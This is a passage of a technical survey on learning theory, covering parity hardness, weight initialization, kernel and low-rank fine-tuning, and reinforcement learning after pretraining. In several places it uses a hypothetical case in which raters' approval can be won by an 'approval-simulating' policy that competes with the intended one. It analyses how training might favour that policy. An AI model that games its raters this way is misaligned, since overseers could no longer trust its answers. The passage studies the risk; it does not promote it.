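where ⟨f, v⟩ is the correlation between f and the neuron's output, and the average E is over random draws of the starting weights. It has no connection with AI alignment.

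Their theorem is that a function whose INAL shrinks faster than every power of 1/n is out of reach of gradient descent in a polynomial number of steps, even if the goal is only a slight improvement on guessing. It comes with several conditions:

- the inputs are independent, unbiased ±1 bits;
- the network is fully connected and of polynomial size;
- the weights start as independent draws from one distribution, or at least the first layer has no preference among the inputs;
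- training uses large batches and gradients with limited precision;
- the INAL calculation uses an activation function such as ReLU, and not a polynomial.

The result also applies when the function is padded with irrelevant bits that increase the input length from n to a slightly higher power of n. For example, a function of 100 bits might become a function of 1,000 bits, 900 of which don't affect the output.

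The proof has three steps, and pretraining invalidates the second. First, a tiny INAL implies that almost all of the function consists of products of many bits, because neurons with random weights correlate measurably with products of a few bits. Second, padding and renaming the inputs produces a large family of functions with almost no correlation between them. Third, the bound from Abbe and Sandon rules out learning that family.

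In simulations with 100 input bits, a three-bit parity and a nine-term staircase had about a twentieth of the INAL of a majority vote, and the networks generalised poorly on both after 100 passes of training. Both functions are learnable in principle, so a low INAL in an experiment indicates only that a function is hard to learn. Abbe and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to tell apart photographs of pairs such as cats and dogs or frogs and trucks. The theorem does not cover photographs, but large differences in INAL went with large differences in final accuracy there too.

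The converse does not need symmetric weights. If some neuron already correlates noticeably with the target, a layer on top can use that correlation to do better than chance, whether the weights are random or pretrained. So a strong correlation in a base model is evidence that a behaviour is easy to learn, but a weak one is not evidence that it is hard to learn, because the theorem that would support that inference no longer applies.

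### When the random distribution itself matters

The parity of all n bits is a special case because reordering the input bits leaves it unchanged, so there is no family of functions to which a symmetry argument could apply. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found that whether gradient descent learns this function depends on the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

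Suppose each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability (the Rademacher distribution). For an input of n bits, a neuron's weighted sum is then n minus twice the number of positions where the input and the weights have opposite signs. The label depends only on whether that number is odd or even, apart from a fixed sign. With four bits and all weights equal to +1, the possible sums are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the labels are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. Each neuron's sum therefore determines the label, and the output layer only has to combine the neurons' responses. Abbe and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent on the output weights can be enough, with about n⁴ ReLU neurons, or about n² if the activation function levels off above a fixed value.

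This fails with Gaussian starting weights, because the sums no longer fall on evenly spaced values and inputs with opposite labels can give almost the same sum. For two-layer ReLU networks with such weights, noisy gradient descent on the loss −y·f(x) beats chance by at most an exponentially small margin unless it runs for exponentially many steps. The 2024 paper also covers weights of ±1 with a random perturbation added to each. Learning still succeeds when the perturbation's standard deviation is of order 1/n, and fails when it is above a certain constant. The theorems do not settle what happens between these two levels.

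Consistent with this, accuracy fell as the perturbation grew in experiments with 50 bits, which used a network with three hidden layers and a different loss function. Setting some of the weights to zero also prevented learning, as did drawing them from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Both changes break the link between the weighted sum and the label. Zero weights remove bits from the sum, and flipping a bit with a weight of ±2 moves the sum by 4, whereas the alternating labels require a move of 2.

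On sparse parities of three and five bits with 50 inputs, by contrast, Abbe and colleagues found no significant difference between Rademacher, perturbed and Gaussian starting weights. A network learning the full parity only has to compute the answer, because every bit is relevant, but a network learning a sparse parity first has to find the relevant bits. Weights drawn independently from the same distribution don't help it find them, whichever distribution is used.

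The proof of the negative result compares the gradient on the real labels with the gradient on random ones, averaged over the starting weights. If the difference is exponentially small, and stays so when random noise moves the weights, training on the real labels proceeds as it would on random ones. Anyone can calculate this difference for a base model and a fine-tuning task. But the proof guarantees failure only when the starting weights are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero, with a Gaussian component.

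### Sparse starting weights

Starting weights can be chosen without knowing the target even if they are not independent draws from one common distribution. Edelman and colleagues gave each hidden neuron only s non-zero weights, at positions chosen at random. If all k relevant bits are among those s, training the neuron only requires distinguishing them from the other s − k bits, which takes roughly s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1).

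Suppose six of 40 input bits are relevant and each neuron starts out connected to s = 9 inputs. A neuron is lucky if its nine inputs include all six relevant bits. Ignoring constants, a lucky neuron needs about 59,000 examples, while a neuron connected to all 40 inputs needs about 102 million. Only about one neuron in 46,000 is lucky, but a very wide network contains some, and training amplifies them. These starting weights carry no information about the target. They reduce the data needed but increase the width needed, which the lower bound allows because it limits only a combination of the number of weights, steps, precision and luck.

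In about 200,000 training runs, with 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons and 100 to a million examples, wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and fewer steps. Sparse starting weights further improved all three in wide networks, and two non-zero weights per neuron worked best. On 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, sparse starting weights sometimes helped, especially when training used only a small fraction of the examples.

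The result complicates the claim that pretraining must carry information about the target to help. Only such information can raise the limit on the signal. But a network can use its scarce resource, usually data, far less efficiently than that limit allows, and then even starting weights that carry no information about the target can help. A pretrained network might offer many ready-made features that serve as the lucky neurons, without requiring more ratings.

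### Earlier training stages that leak the answer

The two-stage curriculum of Cornacchia and Mossel, which begins with inputs that are mostly +1 or mostly −1, is a small model of pretraining because its second stage starts from the weights the first stage produced. Those weights depend on the hidden set, so the lower bound for uninformed starts does not apply to the second stage. But the curriculum requires correct labels for the actual target on inputs the designer chooses, an advantage pretraining usually lacks.

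Information can also come from another model. In distillation, a small network (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher) instead of the original labels. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher with 50,000 hidden neurons and a student with 100 on the parity of six out of 100 input bits. The fully trained teacher's outputs are nearly the same as the labels, so they are just as hard to learn from.

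The teacher's accuracy rose from chance to near perfect at around 10 million steps. During that rise, its outputs correlated with each of the six relevant bits individually, and these correlations later faded. A student reached 100% accuracy after training for a million steps on the outputs of a copy of the teacher from the middle of the rise, and then on those of the final teacher. The intermediate copy was less accurate than the final teacher, but its errors revealed which six bits were relevant. Copies from the start or the end of the rise did not help.

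For a simplified version of this procedure, Panigrahi and colleagues proved that the student needs about 2^k·n²/ε² + k³ examples to reach a loss of ε, compared with at least n^(k−1) when it learns only from the final teacher. With n = 100, k = 6 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two figures are 64 million and 10 billion. The proof assumes large batches, whereas the experiments used one example at a time. Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar effect in BERT, an early language model, which they trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia and books. A small BERT model became more accurate when it learned from a series of the teacher's intermediate versions, the first taken from a point in training when the teacher relied most heavily on nearby words.

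An earlier stage can also train the network on the wrong function. Cornacchia and Mossel define a function, the Hamming mixture, that equals the parity of one set of bits, S, when few of the inputs are +1, and the parity of a separate set, T, when many are. Suppose there are 100 bits, the function switches to T when more than 37 of them are +1, and each bit is +1 with probability 25% in the first stage. Inputs then typically contain about 25 bits equal to +1 and very seldom more than 37, so nearly every label is the parity of S. Having found S does not help the network find T in the second stage, when the bits are unbiased, about 50 of them are +1, and nearly every label is the parity of T.

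Cornacchia and Mossel proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of such stages, there is a Hamming mixture that fully connected networks of polynomial size cannot learn in polynomial time. The proof assumes limited gradient precision and starting weights that favor none of the inputs. In their example, the first stage provides accurate labels and teaches the network which bits matter, but for the wrong range of inputs. Pretraining can fail to help with human ratings in the same way if the text covers questions people can check but contains little about how raters judge questions they can't check.

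## Theorems about fine-tuning from weights that already carry useful features

Lower bounds for uninformed starting weights don't show how much informed weights help, but theorists have worked this out for a few simple models of fine-tuning. The simplest assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear model.

### Fine-tuning as a small change

Let θ0 be the base model's weights, θ the weights after fine-tuning, and f(x; θ) the output on input x. If θ stays close to θ0, then

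f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0).

The right-hand side is linear in θ. Its features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ0), which measure how strongly each weight affects the output on x, and they depend only on the base model. A gradient step on one example x′ then changes the output on any other input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0).

This quantity is the neural tangent kernel. Suppose its value is 10 for a rated question paired with itself and 6 for that question paired with an unrated one. Then a training step that raises the score of the approved kind of answer by 0.5 on the rated question raises it by 0.3 on the unrated one.

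If this account is right, the staircase results have little relevance to fine-tuning, because they describe networks whose features change as the weights grow. A behaviour would be easy to learn if the base model's gradients already represent it well, and hard to learn otherwise.

The original kernel theorems concern very wide networks with random weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for pretrained weights. This version assumes that a wide enough base model, given a suitable prompt, would solve the task almost perfectly before any fine-tuning. For film reviews, the prompt might be "It was ___", with "great" and "terrible" as the possible words for the blank. Fine-tuning then has little left to correct, and the kernel approximation becomes exact as the width grows.

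The account was tested on RoBERTa-base, an early language model that fills in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Fitting the kernel directly, without fine-tuning the network, gave at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance on 12 tasks. On eight of these, fine-tuning also appeared to follow the linear approximation, though the test was lenient and only required the approximation to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

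On some tasks the kernel fell well short of fine-tuning. With 64 examples per label, it matched fine-tuning on film reviews (89.2% against 89.7%) but not on sorting questions by type (77.8% against 93.2%) or on judging whether one sentence follows from another in the SNLI dataset (65.5% against 77.3%). Malladi and colleagues suspect that poor prompts caused the gaps, and the prompt for question types was just a colon. But the base model's accuracy did not reliably predict where the kernel would do well. The kernel did poorly on SNLI, where the base model was already much better than chance, and well on RTE, a task of the same kind where the base model was close to chance.

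Later work disagrees about how general the linear behaviour is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning is not always nearly linear, but that developers can make it so by adding a penalty of (λ/2)·‖θ − θ0‖² to the loss. Without the penalty, the paper's bound on how far the weights move grows in proportion to the training time t. The penalty replaces t in the bound with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. For λ = 0.1 and t = 100, that is about 10 instead of 100. Making fine-tuning linear can reduce performance, because too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the task.

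### Learning a large change to a known network

The kernel account explains little about fine-tuning that changes the weights substantially. Dayi and Chen (2024) analyse such a case in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*. Their work is motivated by LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a correction with far fewer parameters. The smallest such correction, a rank-1 change, moves every neuron's weights along the same direction but by different amounts.

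The base model is a two-layer network

f(x) = λ1·σ(w1·x) + … + λk·σ(wk·x)

with d Gaussian inputs and k neurons, where each weight vector wi has length one. (Here k no longer counts hidden bits.) The labels come from the same network after each wi has become wi + ξ·ci·u. The vector u is an unknown direction of length one, each ci is +1/√k or −1/√k at random, and ξ sets the size of the change. The learner knows the base model and ξ. It guesses the signs of the ci at random, keeps those guesses fixed, and uses online SGD to find u.

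When ξ is very small, the problem reduces to the linear case. When the wi are zero, the labels depend on a single hidden direction, as in the from-scratch problem with Gaussian inputs. Dayi and Chen's main theorem covers the range between these extremes, where the change is comparable in size to the original weights. If the wi are perpendicular to one another, online SGD finds u in about d·k⁴/ε⁴ steps, where ε is the remaining error. The information exponent, which determines how weak the first signal is when training starts from random weights, hardly affects this number. An exponent of 1 saves a factor of k, and all higher exponents give the same formula.

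The base model's features make the difference. Take σ = He3, so that σ(z) = z³ − 3z, and let a be the weighted sum that a neuron already computes and b the contribution of the change. From scratch there is no a, and b³ − 3b has zero correlation with b, so the first gradient contains almost no information about the direction. In fine-tuning, the label depends on

(a + b)³ = a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³,

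and the term 3a²b contains b to the first power, multiplied by something the network can already compute. The same thing happens in a staircase function, where a term that the network has learned exposes the next one.

An example with d = 10,000 shows the size of the effect. Let m be the overlap between the learner's guess at the direction and the true direction u. At the start, m is about 1/√d = 0.01. For He3, the average product of two neurons' outputs is proportional to the cube of the cosine between their weight vectors.

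- From scratch, the cosine is m. The slope of m³ is 3m², or 0.0003 at the start.
- In fine-tuning, suppose the change to a neuron is half as long as its original weights and the learner has guessed the sign correctly. The cosine is then (1 + m/4)/1.25, and the slope of its cube is about 0.38.

The second signal is more than a thousand times stronger, and it does not shrink as d grows. Neurons with wrongly guessed signs push the other way, but the two groups rarely cancel in a large network. With k neurons, one group typically outnumbers the other by about √k. If the wrong guesses outweigh the right ones, training finds −u, which identifies the direction equally well.

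He3 meets the theorem's conditions on the activation function. Its slope grows no faster than a power of z, and its Hermite coefficients decay quickly enough because only one is nonzero. Dayi and Chen show that every polynomial satisfies the remaining condition, which limits how much the output can vary when the input does. The table compares the two formulas, omitting constants, logarithms and ε.

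| Inputs d | Information exponent | From scratch | Fine-tuning, k = 4 | Fine-tuning, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 100 million | 2.56 million | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 trillion | 2.56 million | 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1 trillion | 256 million | 10 billion |

With 10,000 inputs and an exponent of 3, the advantage disappears once the network has ten neurons. It returns with more inputs or a higher exponent. The omitted factors are large, since ε = 0.1 alone multiplies the fine-tuning figures by 10,000. These figures are also upper bounds, so fine-tuning may need far fewer steps. The theorem's high probability of success applies when k is large. With four neurons and equal output weights, the random signs cancel in 6 of 16 cases, and the learner would have to guess again.

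### The same target from scratch

The from-scratch column is for a target with one hidden direction, but the fine-tuning target has k neurons, so Dayi and Chen also compare the two ways of learning on the same target. They choose σ to be the Hermite polynomial of degree p, for any p above 2, and construct the old weights so that the change exactly cancels their overlaps with one another. The new weight vectors are then perpendicular, which makes the target hard to learn from scratch.

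The lower bound applies to algorithms that learn only from averages of the label times a function of the input, with each average known to within an error τ. Such an algorithm needs about d^(p/2) averages, or a τ as small as d^(−p/4). With d = 10,000 and p = 5, that is 10 billion averages or an error of 0.00001. Fine-tuning from the base model needs a number of examples proportional to d, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on k and ε.

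This is consistent with the lower bounds that hold for any uninformed initialization. The proof of the from-scratch bound rotates the target at random, so a learner without the base model has to find all k of the target's directions. The base model's weights already contain most of that information, so fine-tuning only has to find u.

The comparison depends on excluding methods that reuse examples. Such methods could narrow the gap considerably, as Dandi and colleagues' result for He3 suggests. Dayi and Chen reply that some activation functions remain hard even for these methods, while their own fine-tuning bound still grows only in proportion to d.

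### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that u is perpendicular to all the existing weight vectors. Dayi and Chen give an example in which, without this assumption, more than one solution fits the data perfectly. They also assume Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network, changes of equal size to every neuron, and labels that some rank-1 change reproduces exactly. In their analysis, SGD trains only the direction u, whereas LoRA also trains how much each neuron's weights change.

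Some of these restrictions mattered little in simulations. Training the direction and the amounts together was about twice as fast, and learning curves looked similar when u partly overlapped with the existing weights. But a linear approximation could not reach a low loss when the change was comparable in size to the original weights.

In simulations with He3, 1,000 inputs and 20 neurons, the initial plateau also grew longer as ξ, which sets the size of the change, increased. Dayi and Chen expect fine-tuning to become hard when the change to each neuron is about d^(1/4) times as long as its original weights, or ten times as long for d = 10,000.

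In the software raters' case, if each policy required a moderate rank-1 change to the same base model, the policies' information exponents from scratch would poorly predict which one fine-tuning learns sooner. The size of each change and the signal from existing features would matter more, but the theorem gives only an upper bound on the time, so it doesn't determine which policy would be learned first.

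### Paying only for the missing features

A simpler model makes it possible to count what pretraining saves. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study a network that computes

β1x1 + β2x2 + … + βdxd, with βj = uj·vj.

The output is linear in the inputs, but each coefficient is a product of two trainable weights. Only s of the d true coefficients are non-zero. The base model starts with some non-zero coefficients, which may or may not be the relevant ones.

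Gradient descent changes uj at a rate proportional to vj, and vj at a rate proportional to uj. A coefficient whose weights are both near zero therefore grows very slowly at first, while an inherited coefficient can adjust at once. Reversing the sign of an inherited coefficient is harder, because it has to shrink to zero and then grow with the opposite sign.

Declèves and colleagues make this precise in the limit where the two weights behind each coefficient start out equal in size. If the data contain no noise, training picks the solution with the smallest total penalty among all those that fit the data. The penalties are

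- |βj| for a coefficient that was zero in the base model;
- zero for an inherited coefficient that keeps its sign, whatever its size;
- 2|βj| for an inherited coefficient that changes sign.

Let m be the number of relevant coefficients that the base model lacks or has with the wrong sign, and f the number of irrelevant ones it has. With Gaussian inputs, a number of examples of order

s + f + m·log d

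is enough to recover the true coefficients exactly. The factor log d is the cost of searching among all d inputs, and only the m missing or wrongly signed coefficients incur it. The table applies the formula to d = 10,000 and s = 50, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

| Base model | m | f | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No non-zero coefficients | 50 | 0 | 511 |
| 45 relevant coefficients, all with the right sign | 5 | 0 | 96 |
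| 45 relevant coefficients, 5 with the wrong sign | 10 | 0 | 142 |
| 45 relevant with the right sign, 100 irrelevant | 5 | 100 | 196 |
| 45 relevant with the right sign, 500 irrelevant | 5 | 500 | 596 |

In the last row, the irrelevant features raise the number of examples given by the formula more than the relevant ones lower it. The guarantee is therefore worse than the one for training from scratch. Actual performance could still be better, because the formula gives a sufficient number of examples and fewer might be enough.

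Under the formula, pretraining can also reverse which of two targets takes fewer examples to learn. Suppose target A depends on 20 features and target B on 50. From scratch, A takes about 204 examples and B about 511. If the base model already has 45 of B's features with the right signs and none of A's, B takes only 96 examples. A takes 249, because all 45 inherited features are irrelevant to it.

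When labels are noisy, training to convergence fits the noise, so the learner has to stop early. Declèves and colleagues prove that, when the signal is strong enough, training finds all the relevant features before it adds any new irrelevant ones. Their proof requires on the order of m² + m·f additional examples, though they believe a better proof could remove this requirement. But irrelevant features inherited from the base model may remain, because the penalty doesn't remove an inherited coefficient that keeps its sign. If a base model already associates a confident tone with good answers, fine-tuning on noisy ratings could similarly leave that association in place.

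The analogy is loose because each feature in this network has its own pair of weights and the inputs are independent. In a language model, many features share weights, so adjusting one feature may disturb others. The analysis also takes the base model as given, so it does not explain how pretraining would select the right features.

### Stored knowledge that fine-tuning does not reach

Useful features save examples only if fine-tuning can use them. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer that first learns facts from sentences with varied wording, such as "was born in" or "hails from", and then learns to answer questions. During pretraining, the network ties each answer partly to the phrase before it. The questions contain a subject and a question format, but none of these phrases.

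Fine-tuning on some facts can let the network answer questions about others, because it links the question format to the phrases through which the network stored those facts. This works if the fine-tuning facts cover enough of the phrases. Suppose there are 100 phrases and pretraining stated each fact with two of them, chosen at random. Twenty fine-tuning facts would then cover about 33 phrases on average, and 200 facts about 98. If the facts cover too few phrases, the network may fail to answer with a fact it has stored. Experiments with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, two small language models, supported the predicted trends.

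For the software raters, this suggests why fine-tuning on questions that people can check might bring out correct answers to questions they can't. It also suggests that this could fail if the base model stores its knowledge of the harder questions in a form that isn't used to answer the rated ones.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

More pretraining can make a language model harder to fine-tune, although these theorems might suggest that it always makes fine-tuning easier. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found an example in OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They took versions of the model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.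 After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far less text per weight. The versions of OLMo-1B came from a single training run, so they differed in learning rate as well as amount of pretraining. To remove this confound, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

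The small models showed the same pattern. Adding fixed-size random noise to the weights did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Beyond some point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement in the base model. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each model, performance on two of the fine-tuning tasks eventually got worse with more pretraining.

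They also proved that longer pretraining can lead to a higher pretraining loss after fine-tuning in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the pretraining task and 3 in the fine-tuning task. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, its strength stays at 0 during fine-tuning, and it adds (0 − 1)² = 1 to the pretraining loss. If pretraining continues until the network learns the feature, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3, and it adds (3 − 1)² = 4.

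Most of this evidence concerns how much fine-tuning damages existing abilities. The theorems of Dayi and Chen and of Declèves and colleagues concern how many steps or examples it takes to learn a new target, so the findings are compatible. But counting the useful features in the base model doesn't show how fragile they are.

A smaller learning rate or a penalty on moving away from the base model can reduce the damage. In the linear network, a stronger penalty delays the point at which more pretraining becomes harmful, but also makes the network fit the new task less well. Such a penalty directly favours policies close to the base model, even if another policy would earn a somewhat higher reward.

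## Parity and reasoning tasks when reinforcement learning follows pretraining

The theorems about fine-tuning describe simple networks, but researchers have also trained full language models on parity. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of Google's language model LaMDA, with between 244 million and 64 billion weights, to give the parity of a whole string of zeros and ones.

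### Fine-tuning language models on parity

The models were trained on strings of up to about 20 bits and then tested on strings of up to 40. Models of every size did almost perfectly on the lengths they had trained on and much worse on other lengths. The largest model had more than 200 times as many weights as the smallest and failed in the same way.

The models' success on the training lengths does not contradict the lower bounds for sparse parity, because this task has no hidden set of bits. The answer depends only on how many ones the string contains, and a further experiment suggests that the models relied on this. All strings in that experiment had 30 bits, and the training strings had between 10 and 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% within that range and no better than guessing outside it. Anil and colleagues infer that the models counted the ones and learned the answer for each count, a method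 that does not work for counts absent from training.

Anil and colleagues also trained models to write out intermediate steps, which they call a scratchpad. For the string 1 1 0 1, the scratchpad is 1 0 0 1, the running parity after each bit. Fine-tuning on scratchpads didn't solve the problem either. On long strings the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which they got right on shorter strings.

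Prompting worked better than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story about a coin that some people flip and others leave alone, and showed a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few worked examples, each with a handful of people. Without fine-tuning, the model could often track the coin correctly for up to 20 people. Fine-tuning on these worked examples improved it further. But when they fine-tuned the model on an artificial format that it had handled poorly, it again failed on long strings. They suggest that fine-tuning carries over to longer problems when the pretrained model can already do the task, though they did not test this rigorously.

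These results are from 2022, and later models can handle much longer strings if they can reason in writing. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that had been trained to reason on the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 strings of each tested length, from 2 to 500 bits. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length. The decline had a typical scale of 25 bits for the smallest model and 103 for the largest, according to the statistical model that fitted parity better, but the models in between did not follow a steady trend.

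A small, constant chance of error at each step would produce this kind of decline. If a model misreads 1% of the bits, its final answer is right on about 83% of 20-bit strings and 57% of 100-bit strings. Such a model has learned the rule but sometimes makes mistakes in applying it.

Parity tasks remain hard to answer in a single step. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, scored 49.6% on a parity task when it had to answer at once and 76.5% when it could reason first. A 7-billion-weight model trained on such tasks with reinforcement learning scored 98.3%, with reasoning about a sixth as long. The two models differ in more than this training, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

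Pretraining can also help with parity without making parity easier to learn by gradient descent. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model labelled examples and asked it to propose short programs that might have produced the labels. They ran each program on examples held back from the prompt and kept the most accurate one. On tasks that included several kinds of parity, this procedure often recovered the exact rule from 200 examples, while fine-tuned models often fitted the same examples but failed on new inputs.

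This procedure did not change any weights. Pretraining helped by making the guesses good. Random guesses would have been useless, since there are about 10^21 strings of just ten characters. Reinforcement learning also has a model propose answers and checks them, but it uses the results to change the weights.

### Rare worked answers and a 50-bit parity

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies how adding a reinforcement learning stage can succeed at parity where next-token prediction alone fails. In the main experiments, the transformers start from random weights and train only on synthetic parity strings, so the next-token prediction stage is a model of pretraining that uses no natural text.

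Each training sequence begins with d random bits, written as +1 or −1, and continues with an answer in one of two forms:

- A short answer gives the product of all d bits and stops.
- A long answer gives x1, then x1x2, then x1x2x3, and so on up to the product of all d bits, and stops.

A fraction p of the training sequences have long answers, and the rest have short ones. Both kinds are always correct, but short answers are much harder because they require computing the parity of all d bits in one step. In a long answer, each new number is the product of the previous result and the next bit.

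With d = 50 and p = 75%, the transformers soon learned to write long, correct answers. With p = 25%, they still did no better than chance after 12.8 million sequences (50,000 training steps of 256 each). These results are for greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest probability. The transformers went from failure to success at a p of about one third.

The models below that threshold had learned the long procedure. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled answers from a model's output probabilities, it gave long answers about as often as they appeared in the training data, and these were correct. Its other answers were short and right half the time. For p = 25%, overall accuracy was therefore about 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%.

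The threshold of one third follows from greedy decoding on this mixture. Suppose a model has learned the long answers but can only guess the short ones. The first token of a long answer is always x1, and the first token of a short answer equals x1 half the time. With p = 25%, x1 is therefore the more likely first token, at 62.5%. Long answers account for 25 of those 62.5 percentage points, so after writing x1 the model continues with probability 40% and stops with probability 60%. Greedy decoding therefore stops after x1, which matches the true parity only half the time. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping when p exceeds (1 − p)/2, which means p must exceed one third.

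Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. For p = 25%, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a tiny fraction of the sequences used in the first stage, and answers grew from 1 token to 50. Three algorithms produced this result, although one was unstable with a high sampling temperature and a reward that checked only the final answer. Reinforcement learning could also fail if the switch came too early in the first stage, even when answers became longer.

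### Doubling the odds

The simplest of the three algorithms, STaR, samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. For example, a model that gives long answers 10% of the time might produce 100 long answers and 900 short ones in a sample of 1,000. All 100 long answers are correct, as are 450 of the short ones, so long answers make up 100/550, or 18%, of the answers kept. If the model learns to reproduce this mixture exactly, it will give long answers 18% of the time in the next round.

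In general, each round changes the share of long answers from p to 2p/(1 + p). The odds of a long answer, p/(1 − p), double each round because the check removes half of the short answers and none of the long ones.

| Round | Share of long answers | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy of greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 47% | 74% | 100% |
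| 4 | 64% | 82% | 100% |
| 5 | 78% | 89% | 100% |

These figures rest on the idealised assumptions that long answers are always right, short ones are right exactly half the time, and each round of training reproduces the filtered mixture perfectly. They still explain why accuracy can jump from 50% to 100% in one round while the model's probabilities change gradually. The reward does not depend on length, so long answers become more common only because they are right more often.

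Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simpler model, in which a separate linear predictor produces each token. Each predictor's inputs include the products of the latest token with each of the original bits, so the model can represent every step of a long answer, but no input is the parity of all the bits. The theorem uses STaR with a reward that checks every step. If p starts below one third, the number of rounds needed is proportional to the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, and the total number of gradient steps is at most a fixed power of d, as long as p is not exponentially small in d.

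Applying the doubling rule to d = 50 shows when this condition matters. If one sequence in 2,500 has a long answer, the share passes one third after 11 rounds. If the share is 2^(−50), doubling would take only about 49 rounds, but a learner would have to see about 10^15 sequences to find one long answer. The number of rounds is therefore rarely the obstacle. The first stage has to contain enough long answers for the model to learn to produce some itself, so that the reward can reinforce them.

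The model learned an easier function during pretraining, and reinforcement learning made it use that function more often. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it ever learned to compute the parity of 50 bits in a single step, so the result is consistent with parity being hard to learn from scratch.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to multiply numbers, again on a mixture of bare answers and worked solutions. For five-digit numbers with 25% worked solutions, reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy from near zero. For seven-digit numbers with 10% worked solutions, none of three models learned the worked procedure during pretraining, and reinforcement learning did not make up for this.

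Tsilivis and colleagues also ran the experiment on models pretrained on real text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems in which only 5% of the solutions included reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model soon matched a version fine-tuned on full reasoning for every problem, and then overtook it. By the end, its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers attribute the later improvement to material from pretraining, which is absent from the parity experiments.

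The same arithmetic works for any two kinds of answer. If a check passes the first kind with probability a and the second with probability b, each round multiplies the odds of the second kind by b/a. The software raters approve the approval-simulating solution every time and the intended one 98% of the time, so the factor is only 1.02 and the odds of the approval-simulating solution take about 35 rounds to double. After a short training run, the policy that the base model already followed more often would probably still be the more common one.

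### Coverage

Coverage is the general name for how much probability a base model already gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing the base model with a reference that gives good answers. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and π̂(y|x) the probability that the base model does. The coverage profile is

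Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y is the reference's answer to it. It measures how often the base model makes a good answer at least N times less likely than the reference does, so a lower value is better.

Suppose the reference always gives the one correct answer to each question. The base model gives that answer 10% of the time on 60 of 100 questions, 1% of the time on 30, and once in 100,000 attempts on the last 10. The ratios are 10, 100 and 100,000, so Cov_20 is 40% and Cov_1000 is 10%.

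N corresponds to a budget of attempts. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues proved that when the number of samples is proportional to N, Best-of-N falls short of the reference by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. In the example, about a thousand attempts per question would be enough for all but the last 10 questions. Good coverage is thus both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work. For reinforcement learning, they write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

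Chen and colleagues' main result is a proof that a model trained on next-token prediction can reach good coverage with much less data than it needs for a low cross-entropy over whole answers. Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, which measures how improbable each next token is under the model, on average. Small errors on each token add up, so cross-entropy over a whole answer tends to get worse as answers get longer. The coverage guarantee does not depend on answer length, and it improves as N grows.

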